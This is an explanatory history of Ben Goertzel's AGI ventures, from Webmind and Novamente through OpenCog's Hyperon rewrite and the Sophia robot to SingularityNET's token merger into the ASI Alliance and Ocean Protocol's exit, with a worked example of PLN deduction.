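# Ben Goertzel's AGI ventures: Webmind, Novamente, AGIRI, OpenCog, SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance

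## Who is Ben Goertzel, and what did Webmind, Novamente and AGIRI do?

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American mathematician, AI researcher and businessman. He has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the range of cognitive tasks humans can, including ones its makers did not build it for. He received a PhD in mathematics from Temple University in Philadelphia in 1990, though Goertzel (2021) lists the year as 1989 in his curriculum vitae. For most of the 1990s he taught mathematics, computer science and psychology at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. In 1997 he returned to the United States and started the first of many organizations meant to produce a thinking machine. He now runs SingularityNET, which sells AI services over a blockchain.

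### The term AGI

Nearly all AI in the 1990s was narrow. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, IBM uses that word for systems that are intelligent only in specialized domains, such as chess. Goertzel privately called the alternative "real AI".

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the name that replaced it, "artificial general intelligence", before Goertzel did. It appears in Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that new technology could set off an arms race. Gubrud meant machines that could replace human brains in running a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He did not think they would need to be conscious.

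The phrase came up again around 2002, when Goertzel and the Brazilian software engineer Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects. As Goertzel tells it in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but had no better one. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

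The main alternative was "strong AI", which Goertzel and Pennachin disliked because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a different idea, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" also echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that "general" overstates things, since any real system will be better at some problems than others. He dates the book to 2005 and IBM to 2007. Gubrud used the term first and Legg later suggested it too, but Goertzel put it in the title of a book and then of a conference.

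### The organizations

Goertzel has usually held several posts at once and has worked with the same few colleagues in one venture after another. In the table, roles before May 2021 come from his curriculum vitae.

| Organization | Years | Goertzel's role | Others in the lead | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind Inc. (first Intelligenesis) | 1997–2001 | Co-founder, chief technology officer | Lisa Pazer, then Andy Siciliano, as chief executives | Closed April 2001 |
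| Novamente LLC | From 2001 | Chief executive to 2011, then chairman | Cassio Pennachin | Goertzel still chairman in May 2021; its AI design lives on in OpenCog |
| Biomind LLC | From 2002 | Chief executive to 2011, chairman to 2016 | – | Goertzel's role ended in 2016 |
| AGIRI | Mid-2000s | Co-organizer | Bruce Klein | Conference work now with the AGI Society |
| OpenCog Foundation | From 2008 | Founder and chairman | Linas Vepstas and Nil Geisweiller, main developers | Work continues in a rewrite, Hyperon |
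| AGI Society | From 2011 | Chairman | Pei Wang, Joscha Bach, Matt Iklé | Active |
| Aidyia Holdings (hedge fund) | 2011–2015 | Chief scientist | – | Goertzel's role ended in 2015 |
| Hanson Robotics | 2014–2020 | Chief scientist, then adviser | David Hanson | Goertzel's role ended in 2020 |
| SingularityNET | From 2017 | Founder and chief executive | David Hanson and Simone Giacomelli, co-founders | Active |
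| ASI Alliance | From 2024 | Head of one founding member | Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol | Founding members have fallen out |

### Webmind

Webmind began in New York under the name Intelligenesis. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after the company closed, lists six founders: Goertzel; Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst who became the first chief executive; Ken Silverman, a college friend of Goertzel's; Onar Aam, a programmer and composer in Norway; Paul Baclace, a Silicon Valley engineer; and Jeff Pressing, a psychology professor in Melbourne who traded the markets in his spare time.

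Pazer's family put up the seed money in early 1998, which was enough for a few months. After a *Wall Street Journal* column, wealthy readers sent cheques, and a small Chicago venture firm invested in early 1999. One of the firm's partners used to pitch Webmind as a cocktail-party investment, because investors would be rich if the machine worked and could say they had been in on an interesting swindle if it failed. Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS, invested his own money in mid-1999 and became chief executive. Goertzel says private and venture investors put in $21 million in total.

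At its largest the company had about 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. Pennachin started the Brazilian office more or less by accident. In 1998, as a 21-year-old student in Belo Horizonte, he answered an online job advertisement and offered to work free for a month.

All these people were building the "AI Engine", which was based on Goertzel's academic theory, the psynet model. The theory treats a mind as a large population of small agents that recognize patterns in one another and create new agents. At first he planned to spread the agents across many computers on the Internet and let intelligence emerge from their interaction. By 1999 the team had found that the framework mattered less than the agents, and they began to build specialized modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals.

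The modules were meant to use each other's output. One set of agents, loosely modelled on neural networks, found rough associations between things, which guided the reasoning agents' search. A process that imitated natural selection produced new concepts, and the reasoning agents then evaluated them. Much of the reasoning design came from Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, who brought an unfinished AI system of his own.

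Even with every module in place, the engine would have had to learn like an infant. The plan was for "Baby Webmind" to learn by interacting with people in a simple simulated world of files, directories and data. It would understand moving house by analogy with moving files from one directory to another. Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, was aiming for programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy.

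The teaching never started. At the beginning of 2001 the team finished version 0.5, some 750,000 lines of Java in which all the modules ran together for the first time. It ran hundreds of times too slowly for serious teaching, which also made it impractical to run the experiments needed to tune its hundreds of interacting settings. One of the Brazilian engineers responded by rewriting the central thought process in about 5,000 lines of C, just as the company was running out of money.

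Meanwhile, the company needed products to sell. Its Market Predictor combined the text of news stories with price data to forecast financial markets. John Rogers, covering the company for the trade press, reported its claim that the technology raised the share of winning trades from 57% to roughly 84%. The product didn't sell, and Goertzel came to think that market-prediction systems are close to impossible to sell because the field has too many frauds and too many clever people fooling themselves. The Classification System, which sorted documents by topic, found a few customers, including the US office of a Swiss bank. Goertzel claimed it was 98% accurate, compared with 40–60% for competitors. The company also made a Recommendation System for shopping websites. None of the main products ran on the full AI Engine, which was too slow. Engineers instead built simpler programs around pieces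 of its code or rules it had generated in advance, so most of the research money was going into an engine that customers couldn't use.

Webmind failed during the dot-com crash, when many prospective customers were laying off their own staff. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest, and Webmind's managers stopped pursuing other backers as hard as they should have. The company pulled out after eight months of negotiation. A replacement round fell through when the press reported a minor scandal about one of the investors. Webmind closed on April 2, 2001. Its Brazilian staff, who had known little of the trouble, learned from a short email that this was their last day.

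In his essay that month Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor preparation and, above all, marketing. The firm had no attractive product to spin off from the research, and it took too long to start charging customers for the expert help they needed. He wished he had asked for five years of funding at the height of the boom. But he still thought the thinking machine was three-quarters finished, and compared it to a rocket that lacked only its nosecone.

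Fifteen years later, Goertzel was harder on himself. In *The film "Machine of Human Dreams"* (2016), he called the whole leadership "incredibly naïve" and said he had been far too optimistic about the work needed to turn a theory of mind into large-scale software. This later judgment fits the facts better. Nobody had taught the engine anything, and it ran too slowly for the experiments that would have shown whether it could learn, so there was no way to know how much of the job was done.

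### Novamente and Biomind

A handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working on the engine without pay. Goertzel went back to theory. He had concluded that Webmind was an unplanned mix of too many algorithms working on one shared store of knowledge, and he now wanted a small set, each designed to help the others when they got stuck. The result was the Novamente Cognition Engine, the direct ancestor of OpenCog. André Senna and Thiago Maia wrote its core in Brazil, working closely with Pennachin. The company that developed it, Novamente LLC, was based in Washington, DC, and had a team of about 15 programmers and scientists, with two people in sales.

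Money was short from the first year. The financier Jeffrey Epstein's foundation gave $100,000 for Goertzel's AGI research in 2001. Coda Story reported in April 2026 that Epstein's payments came to more than $360,000 and that Goertzel was still asking for funds in 2013, after Epstein's 2008 conviction for soliciting a minor for prostitution. Goertzel dates the payments from 2001 to 2016 in *Goertzel vs Epstein*. In July 2019 he told *The New York Times*, in an email that Splinter quoted, that he had "no desire to talk about Epstein right now" and found the press reports "pretty disturbing".

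Most of the income came from selling software and expertise, and biology was the first market Goertzel tried. Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001), issued less than three months after Webmind closed, describes about a dozen former Webmind staff who meant to dominate the market for gene-expression software with "Biomind" technology. Biomind LLC, which Goertzel dates to 2002, looks like the same plan under a new name. It had seven programmers and biologists, one salesperson and a little over $400,000 from private investors. It sold its gene-analysis program, ArrayGenius, to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it helped build the NIH's ImmPort portal for immunology data. Goertzel also credits Biomind with finding "the genetic cause" of Parkinson's disease and the genetic basis of chronic fatigue syndrome.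 These claims go well beyond what medicine accepts, since neither illness has a single known genetic cause.

Novamente won more than twenty consulting contracts. Its team wrote language-search tools for US Army intelligence through a subcontract, a program for the NIH Clinical Center that pulled facts out of medical abstracts, and data-mining software for marketing and financial firms. It also wrote part of a brain-simulation project that Lockheed Martin led for the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

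The consulting work determined what the team could build. A client who wants facts extracted from medical abstracts will pay for a language parser, and such jobs gave the company language tools, notably RelEx, a system for analysing English sentences that the team later released as open source. Very few clients had any reason to pay for the harder task of getting reasoning, learning and memory to work together in one running system. Goertzel lists one grant specifically for AGI research in Novamente's later years, from Enhanced Education between 2008 and 2010. Otherwise he worked on the AGI design alongside the consulting, with a staff about an eighth the size of Webmind's.

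The income was also unreliable. StockMood, a website that rated the mood of financial news, won a Thomson Reuters award in 2008. Goertzel shut it down after the crash that autumn because he expected the mood to be uniformly bad for a while, so nobody would need software to measure it.

Novamente's 2007 plan for AI pets came closest to combining its paid work with its research. It planned to put the pets into virtual worlds such as Second Life, starting with dogs for the Electric Sheep Company, which built content for those worlds. Each pet would begin as something like an infant and learn by acting in the simulated world, with players as teachers. The plan repeated the idea behind Baby Webmind in a much richer setting, with a customer who might pay for it.

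It was a clever idea, but it had the same weakness as the other contracts. A game company only needs a dog that is fun to play with, so it will be satisfied long before the dog can reason about the world, which is the researcher's goal. Novamente built pet-control software called PetBrain and planned to launch it in an online children's game in April 2010. In 2021, Goertzel was still listing that launch as forthcoming.

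### AGIRI and the AGI conferences

Goertzel also responded to the shortage of money by trying to make AGI respectable. In an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he told Muehlhauser (2013) that a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's.

Bruce Klein, a futurist interested chiefly in human immortality, came to Maryland to film Goertzel for a documentary. Goertzel persuaded him that the best way to extend life was to build AGI and have it solve the biology. In 2005 Klein began looking for investors, without success, and decided that they should first raise the profile of AGI. They did this through a nonprofit, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI). Goertzel said he would never have thought of running conferences without Klein.

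Goertzel and Klein held the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Klein handled the logistics and Goertzel invited researchers he knew. They made entry free to attract the right people and paid the costs themselves, with Klein paying the larger part. Goertzel was struck by how many of the AI researchers there had AGI projects they had kept quiet about for fear of hurting their reputations.

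The first full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008, and there has been one every year since. Goertzel insisted that the series take no side on how to build AGI. That brought in people with little in common, such as Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of ideal intelligence; Paul Rosenbloom, who comes from the older tradition of cognitive architectures; and Selmer Bringsjord, who favours formal logic.

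The AGI Society is now responsible for the series. It registered as a nonprofit in Delaware in September 2011 and also publishes the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. As of AGI-26, at San Francisco State University, Hutter and Goertzel steer the conference. Goertzel chairs the society, with Pei Wang as vice chair, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach as secretary and the mathematician Matt Iklé as treasurer. Wang worked for Goertzel at Webmind and Iklé has known him since 1993, so the society's leadership is still close to its founder, although its programme is open.

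In 2006 people had been hiding their interest in AGI from their colleagues, but the conferences soon gave the subject some standing. Google hosted the 2011 meeting at its headquarters, Oxford hosted the 2012 meeting, and Peking University hosted the next. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, sponsored several. Two Turing Award winners gave talks, Richard Sutton in 2010 and Yoshua Bengio in 2014. Goertzel also published a paper on AGI in the mainstream *AI Magazine* with co-authors from IBM and other large firms.

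It is unclear how much these meetings contributed to the later enthusiasm for AGI. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that his community-building had probably had a serious impact, but that nobody can know how the field would have developed without it, and that AGI had not yet had a dramatic success. At that point, the society's journal was still not in the main citation index, and many academics need publications in indexed journals to be promoted. In 2016, Goertzel cited Google's half-billion-dollar purchase of DeepMind and the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI as examples of AGI's arrival in the mainstream. Neither company was using methods that came out of the AGI conferences. Deep learning convinced the investors, but the meetings had made it easier for researchers to admit what they wanted to build, some years before anyone had results to show.

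## What is OpenCog, who has run it, and what has it achieved?

OpenCog is an open-source software project for building AGI. It began in January 2008, when Goertzel's group published much of the code of the Novamente Cognition Engine so that outside programmers could work on it. Goertzel founded the OpenCog Foundation and still heads it. Around 2020 he and his colleagues decided to rewrite the software almost from scratch, under the name Hyperon.

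### People and money

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sponsored several of OpenCog's first researchers and engineers. Goertzel also worked there, and the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces him as a former director of research. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, brought in more programmers in 2008 and 2009.

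The institute later stopped its support. OpenCog found other backers in Hong Kong, including the government, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Hanson Robotics, which makes humanoid robots and began using OpenCog in 2013. In a November 2013 press release, Jeffrey Epstein's foundation announced that he was backing "the First Free Thinking Robots".

The AI design is mainly Goertzel's, but other people wrote most of the software. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), the fullest history of the project, credits Linas Vepstas with the pattern matcher, the program that searches OpenCog's memory. Nil Geisweiller, who met Goertzel in 2008, became the lead developer of OpenCog's reasoning system. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov first worked on connecting OpenCog to deep learning software, then became the core developers of Hyperon's programming language. André Senna,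 who co-wrote Novamente's core in Brazil, also has a leading role in Hyperon.

OpenCog became a founding member of SingularityNET in 2017, and the work gradually moved there. By 2023 Hyperon was mostly the product of a small group at SingularityNET and TrueAGI, a company that wants to sell Hyperon to businesses. Goertzel admitted that year that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community. The old software was hard to use, it had no simple demonstrations for newcomers to build on, and few programmers were interested in AGI at the time. The failure was serious because volunteers were supposed to supply the labour that Novamente could never afford. Goertzel's speaker biography for the SoCal Linux Expo nevertheless describes Hyperon as the largest AGI initiative outside Big Tech, without giving a headcount or a budget.

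TrueAGI may also bring back Novamente's old problem. TrueAGI's chief operating officer, Robert Werko, pointed out in the 2023 paper that serving paying customers can distract a team from its research, because those customers need things a research system can do without, such as security and an easy start for new users.

### How the design works

Webmind's program cycled through its many agents. Novamente instead kept all its knowledge in one shared network, and its program cycled through a short list of thinking processes that each read and changed the network. OpenCog inherited that network, the AtomSpace.

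The AtomSpace consists of nodes and links, which the developers call atoms. A node can stand for an object, a word or a concept. A link can join any number of nodes, and it can also point to another link. To store "Anna believes that cats are mammals", for example, the system links "cats" to "mammals" and then links "Anna" to that link. An ordinary graph database needs extra nodes to store the same fact, and they make searching clumsier.

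Atoms also carry numerical truth values and attention values. A truth value consists of a strength, which is a probability, and a confidence, which rises with the amount of evidence. In the usual version, n observations give a confidence of n/(n + k), where k is a constant the designer chooses. An attention value records how useful the atom is now and how much it is worth keeping for later.

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is the part that reasons. Its basic step is deduction, which estimates how many As are Cs from how many As are Bs and how many Bs are Cs. Suppose that 80% of the students in a city live near a railway station, and that 90% of all the people who live near a station take the train every week. Half of the city's residents live near a station, and 60% of all residents take the train every week. What share of students do? In PLN's notation, sAB = 0.8, sBC = 0.9, sB = 0.5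 and sC = 0.6, and the formula is:

sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB·sBC)/(1 − sB)

The first term, for students near a station, is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second covers the other 20% of students. Train users near a station make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the city, so the remaining 0.15 live elsewhere. Half the city lives elsewhere, so 0.15/0.5, or 30%, of those people take the train. The second term is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the answer is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78.

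The formula assumes that being a student makes no difference once we know where somebody lives. More precisely, A and C must be independent both among the Bs and among everyone who is not a B. If the university is next to the station and students walk to class, 0.78 will be far too high. If students are only 5% of the city, the four inputs are compatible with any answer from 0 to 100%. PLN's answer is a sensible guess when nothing else is known, but a long chain of such guesses can produce a large error, so the system needs to track confidence as well as probability.

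OpenCog must also choose which deductions to make, since even a modest store of knowledge allows far too many. Its attention allocation system treats importance as a kind of money. Atoms gain importance when they prove useful to a process, lose some while they stay in active memory, and pass some on to their neighbours. The system eventually forgets atoms that have none left.

MOSES, the evolutionary part, learns small programs from data. For example, it might look for a rule that distinguishes sick people from healthy people by their gene readings. It generates many candidate programs, scores them, and uses what the best ones have in common to generate the next batch. The resulting programs are often short enough for a person to read, and PLN can reason about them.

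None of these methods is close to general intelligence alone. Goertzel hypothesizes that they can help each other when one gets stuck, as he had intended in Novamente, and he calls this cognitive synergy. Without it, OpenCog would be a set of narrow tools attached to the same database. For example, if PLN faces thousands of possible next steps, the attention values can narrow them down. If PLN still makes no progress, MOSES can search the data for a new pattern, which gives PLN another premise to reason from.

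For a long time the synergy was more a plan than a working feature. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), written nine years after the code became public, Goertzel said that each process in OpenCog still ran in its own way, partly for historical reasons, and that some kept part of their workings outside the shared memory. The software did not yet control them systematically by the common scheme his theory called for. He planned to fix that in 2017–18 and listed places where the "potential" for synergy existed.

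### Hyperon and MeTTa

The old code was too slow and too hard to use. When Potapov and Bogdanov connected it to Torch, a deep learning library, OpenCog lagged so far behind the neural network software that the combination was inefficient. Goertzel also had new mathematics he wanted to build into the foundations. So the team kept the AtomSpace and the theory of mind and replaced most of the rest.

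The biggest change is a new programming language, MeTTa. Its programs are stored in the AtomSpace, in the same form as the system's knowledge. One of Potapov's examples has two facts, that Fritz croaks and that Fritz eats flies, and two rules, that whatever croaks and eats flies is a frog and that frogs are green. If we ask whether Fritz is green, MeTTa returns "True". We can also ask what is green, and it returns "Fritz". If we ask whether Sam, who isn't mentioned in the facts, is green, MeTTa reduces the question to whether Sam croaks and eats flies and stops there, rather than returning "False".

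Potapov argues for a new language on the grounds that a reasoning engine can use a Python function but cannot easily examine it or reason about it. A MeTTa rule is stored in memory like any other item, so PLN could in principle evaluate it, and another MeTTa program could replace it. Goertzel wants this because he expects an advanced Hyperon to redesign itself.

The same freedom makes MeTTa awkward for people. It has no special word for defining a function, and programmers can rename almost anything, including the equals sign. Adam Vandervorst, another of its developers, described a colleague who had used the comma to represent a pair of items. The colleague's code broke when the team later gave the comma a special meaning in searches.

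In the 1990s Goertzel decided that serious AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because they tend to find 30 years later that they have spent their careers on the language. He thinks this time is different because his team already knew from earlier prototypes what it needed to write. That is a fair reply, but the team's needs have kept changing. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposed a new "potential cognitive kernel" for PRIMUS, the current name for the cognitive design that Hyperon is meant to run, and called the team's choice of underlying logic tentative.

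The target in the 2023 roadmap was an alpha version by about the end of March 2024. The software was still in alpha in November 2025, when SingularityNET released versions of the AtomSpace and MeTTa that Goertzel called "extremely fast and scalable", according to IT Brief Australia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025). Neither that report nor his interview in DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI* gives speed figures or a comparison with other software.

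### Measured results

There is no known benchmark score for Hyperon as a whole. Good scores for single parts, such as MOSES, would not substitute for one, because Goertzel's claim is about what the parts do together.

Evidence of practical use is also thin. In December 2017, during SingularityNET's token sale, VentureBeat reported that more than fifty companies were using OpenCog, including Huawei and Cisco. In 2023, Goertzel himself said that OpenCog had been used in "a few practical applications". That year, he and colleagues also wrote that their early Hyperon systems lacked many aspects of an ordinary one-year-old's general intelligence.

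Most of the demonstrations the team listed were still ideas, such as an assistant that plays Minecraft. The most promising was in biology. A sister company, Rejuve Biotech, had studied flies that live five to eight times as long as normal ones, and the team was trying to use PLN to work out which of the genetic causes might carry over to humans. The problem suits PLN well because there is too little data for deep learning but a lot of existing knowledge to reason with. In 2023 the experiment had not yet produced a result.

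The team now has a plan for measuring progress. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (2026), Goertzel describes OmegaClaw, a system that joins a large language model to a Hyperon memory and reasoning tools. He wants groups of these agents to turn his research papers into code, adding one mechanism at a time and keeping it only if it helps. While working out the details, he and his colleagues noticed that they had no set of tests to judge this by. They have since drafted ten test environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory.

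One part of this plan would finally test cognitive synergy. The team would run the same system with neither of two new mechanisms, with each one alone, and with both. Synergy would mean that the two together improve the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. Goertzel accepts that the test may not find synergy, and he lists in advance some results that should not count as evidence for it, such as a single impressive demonstration. These are good standards, but they come 25 years after he started designing algorithms to help each other, and no results are out yet.

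### Sophia

The best-known machine to use OpenCog is Sophia, a humanoid robot with a lifelike face. Goertzel was chief scientist of its maker, Hanson Robotics, when Sophia became famous, and his last role there ended in 2020.

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship, and David Hanson, the company's founder, described the robot as "basically alive". The software was much more modest. CNBC reported in 2018 that it consisted of prewritten scripts, a chat system, and OpenCog for general reasoning. An audience could not tell which of them was producing an answer.

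Goertzel defended the robot Sophia in The Verge in November 2017. He conceded that it was not AGI but considered it a work of art. He also argued that people cannot follow an explanation of how a logic engine prunes its search, whereas a beautiful smiling face gives them the feeling that AGI may be near. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the project "complete bullshit" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI".

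LeCun was right about the impression Sophia gave. Goertzel did tell a reporter the truth, but his defence amounts to saying that a false impression is useful if it makes people believe in AGI. The false impression was particularly useful to him because he and Hanson had co-founded SingularityNET, which held its token sale the following month. By 2023 OpenCog's part in the robot was even less clear. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that they were using large language models for the dialogue of Sophia and two other robots, and hoped to add a Hyperon memory.

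### The forecasts

In 2014 Goertzel published *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to drive progress faster than people can follow. It had not happened by 2024, when the ten years ended. The "if" in the title makes the forecast hard to judge, because Goertzel can say that nobody tried his approach with enough money. Companies spent enormous sums on AI in that decade, but on neural networks.

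His later forecasts are easier to check. In July 2023 he expected AGI in three to seven years (Krohn 2023, *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel*), and in early 2024 he gave Koetsier a similar forecast (*AGI in 3 to 8 years*). In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) considered AGI in 2026 possible but improbable and gave 2027–28 as his best guess. (He also wrote there that he had coined the term "AGI", which contradicts his earlier account.) In February 2026 he said that people were still better at imaginative leaps and "should enjoy it for a couple more years" (cryptonewz 2026). These forecasts are reasonably consistent, and none of the deadlines has passed.

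Goertzel's forecasts of how AGI would arrive have done worse. In 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that large language models struggled with the kind of systematic, many-step reasoning needed for groundbreaking theorems. By May 2026 he was arguing in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that progress from scaling had flattened, with ten times the computing power roughly doubling benchmark performance.

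OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that it qualified as AGI (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Within days the company also announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and that Astra had formalized and verified the proof. Goertzel deserves credit for predicting in January that AI might make progress on problems of this rank during the year. But the breakthrough came from a company built on large neural models, in the kind of work he had described in his 2023 paper as hard for them. He can still argue that scaling alone did not produce it, since the labs also changed how they train models and how long they let them reason, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the approach had stalled.

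Whether Astra is AGI depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs, compares the model with tests researchers have proposed over the years. It notes that Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both announced AGI's arrival without naming a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted one. The proposed tests range from Turing's imitation game to having a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

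Astra's results were very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The result most relevant to Goertzel's criticism is from ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. On 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. The organization behind the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and nobody had tried Astra on some other proposed tests. Still, ARC-AGI-3 was designed to measure how well a system copes with something new, which Goertzel had said these models could not do well.

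## How did SingularityNET become part of the ASI Alliance, and who controls it?

The nonprofit SingularityNET Foundation runs the online marketplace for AI services that Goertzel and his co-founders started in 2017. In 2024 he agreed to merge the marketplace's currency with those of two other projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, and the three called themselves the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. Ocean left the next year, and the founders have been fighting over money since.

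### Tokens and the marketplace

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep copies of, and a token is a tradable unit on that record. An organization can create tokens and sell some to the public, much as a company sells shares, but token buyers usually get no legal claim on the organization's profits or property. Tokens can also give their holders votes. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), token holders vote on how to spend a common fund, and software is supposed to carry out their decision.

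SingularityNET sold its first token, called AGI, in December 2017 and raised about $36 million in roughly a minute. That was more than Webmind ever raised, and it let Goertzel fund AGI research without depending on consulting clients. But the foundation held much of its wealth in its own token, so its research budget rose and fell with the crypto market. In 2021 the foundation replaced the AGI token with a new one, AGIX.

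The developer of an AI service, such as speech transcription, lists it on the network with a price per use. A buyer locks tokens in an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money until certain conditions are met. With each request, the buyer's software sends the seller a signed note promising the total owed so far. If the buyer locks up 10 tokens and each use costs 0.1, the first note is for 0.1 tokens and the second is for 0.2. The seller checks each note, does the work, and eventually presents the last note to the escrow contract for payment. This avoids a blockchain fee on every request.

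The blockchain handles only the listing and the payment. The AI runs on the seller's computers, as with any other online service, so the buyer still has to trust the seller to run the advertised model.

Evidence that many people buy AI this way is hard to find. The token's price doesn't show how many do, because traders can buy AGIX without using a service. Cambridge Judge Business School describes such tokens as a currency, an incentive and an investment, and estimates that AI and computing tokens together make up only 1–2% of the crypto market.

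SingularityNET has also started several ventures, including NuNet, which lets people rent out spare computing power; Rejuve, which works on longevity; Cogito, a finance project; and SingularityDAO, which manages crypto investments. By 2024, all four had issued their own tokens.

### The merger

On March 27, 2024, SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol announced that they would combine their tokens into one, ASI. Fetch.ai, based in Cambridge, England, makes software agents meant to find services and do business for their owners. Its chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, was an early investor in DeepMind. Ocean Protocol, which Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy founded, lets people sell access to data.

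*Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024) sets out the terms. Fetch.ai's token, FET, would take the new name, and Fetch.ai would create 1.48 billion more for holders of the other two tokens. The partners based the exchange rates on a snapshot of the market on March 25. The old supplies in this table are calculated from those rates and the new allocations.

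| Token | Maximum supply before merger | ASI per token | ASI for its holders | Share of ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FET | 1.15 billion | 1 | 1.15 billion | 44% |
| AGIX | 2.00 billion | 0.433350 | 867 million | 33% |
| OCEAN | 1.41 billion | 0.433226 | 611 million | 23% |

At that week's prices, the combined supply was worth $7.5 billion, or about $2.85 per token. This was a market valuation, and the alliance had far less money to spend.

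The merger needed a majority vote in each community. Voting opened on April 2, and holders approved the plan that month "with overwhelming support", according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company. That doesn't show how broad the support was, since a few large holders can produce a lopsided result if most others don't vote. The three tokens had 225,000 wallets between them, plus several hundred thousand holders with tokens on exchanges.

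The partners planned to merge the tokens on June 13, but two days before, they postponed the merger to July 15. *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Announces Revised Timeline for Token Merger* (2024) attributes the delay to exchanges and other outside firms that were not ready. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, then declined to convert its customers' tokens. The partners had promised that people who kept tokens on an exchange would not need to do anything, but Coinbase customers had to move theirs to a private wallet and make the swap themselves.

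The partners only partly merged their tokens. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains that they never created a new token contract and that most exchanges still list the common token as FET. Conversion was voluntary, so AGIX and OCEAN continued to exist. In September 2024 the alliance added a fourth member, CUDOS, which supplies computing power, and absorbed its token.

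The organizations also stayed separate. Goertzel became chief executive of the alliance, Sheikh became its chairman, and Pon and McConaghy represented Ocean on the governing council. But each foundation kept its own legal identity, staff and token treasury, and under the merger announcement, each was "free to do as they like". Goertzel therefore had no authority over his partners' money.

This was a risky way to share a currency. If one member sells a large amount of FET, it keeps the proceeds, but the fall in price hurts every holder. The partners could have pooled their treasuries or agreed to limit sales, but neither measure appears in the announcement.

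The technical side has also moved slowly. The alliance planned a blockchain, ASI:Chain, on which AI agents could operate without human supervision. *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026) reports that it was still in developer testing in July 2026. Fetch.ai advertised 2.7 to 3 million agents, but an audit by Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha, cited by Hayes, found just over 36,000 active ones. The larger number seems to include every registered agent.

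### Ocean's exit and the missing FET

On October 9, 2025, Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the alliance, effective immediately. It said that its future funding was secure and that it would use part of the profits from its spin-offs to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens. Reducing the supply is meant to raise the price of the remaining tokens, which would make little sense if OCEAN were still going to be converted into FET.

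By Hayes's account, Ocean also complained that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert all the OCEAN in its treasury, and it called the alliance's governance "administratively heavy, slow, and prioritizing show over practical product development". Fetch.ai and SingularityNET disputed this description. Their first public replies were mild. The alliance posted that "transitions are natural", and Fetch.ai said the partnership had always been voluntary.

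In *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the alliance's directors gave their preliminary view that Ocean was in "apparent breach" of contract, chiefly because it had invited exchanges to list OCEAN again. They suspended the bridge, the software that holders used to swap OCEAN for FET. They also asked lawyers whether the community could vote to destroy the 110 million FET still set aside for those swaps.

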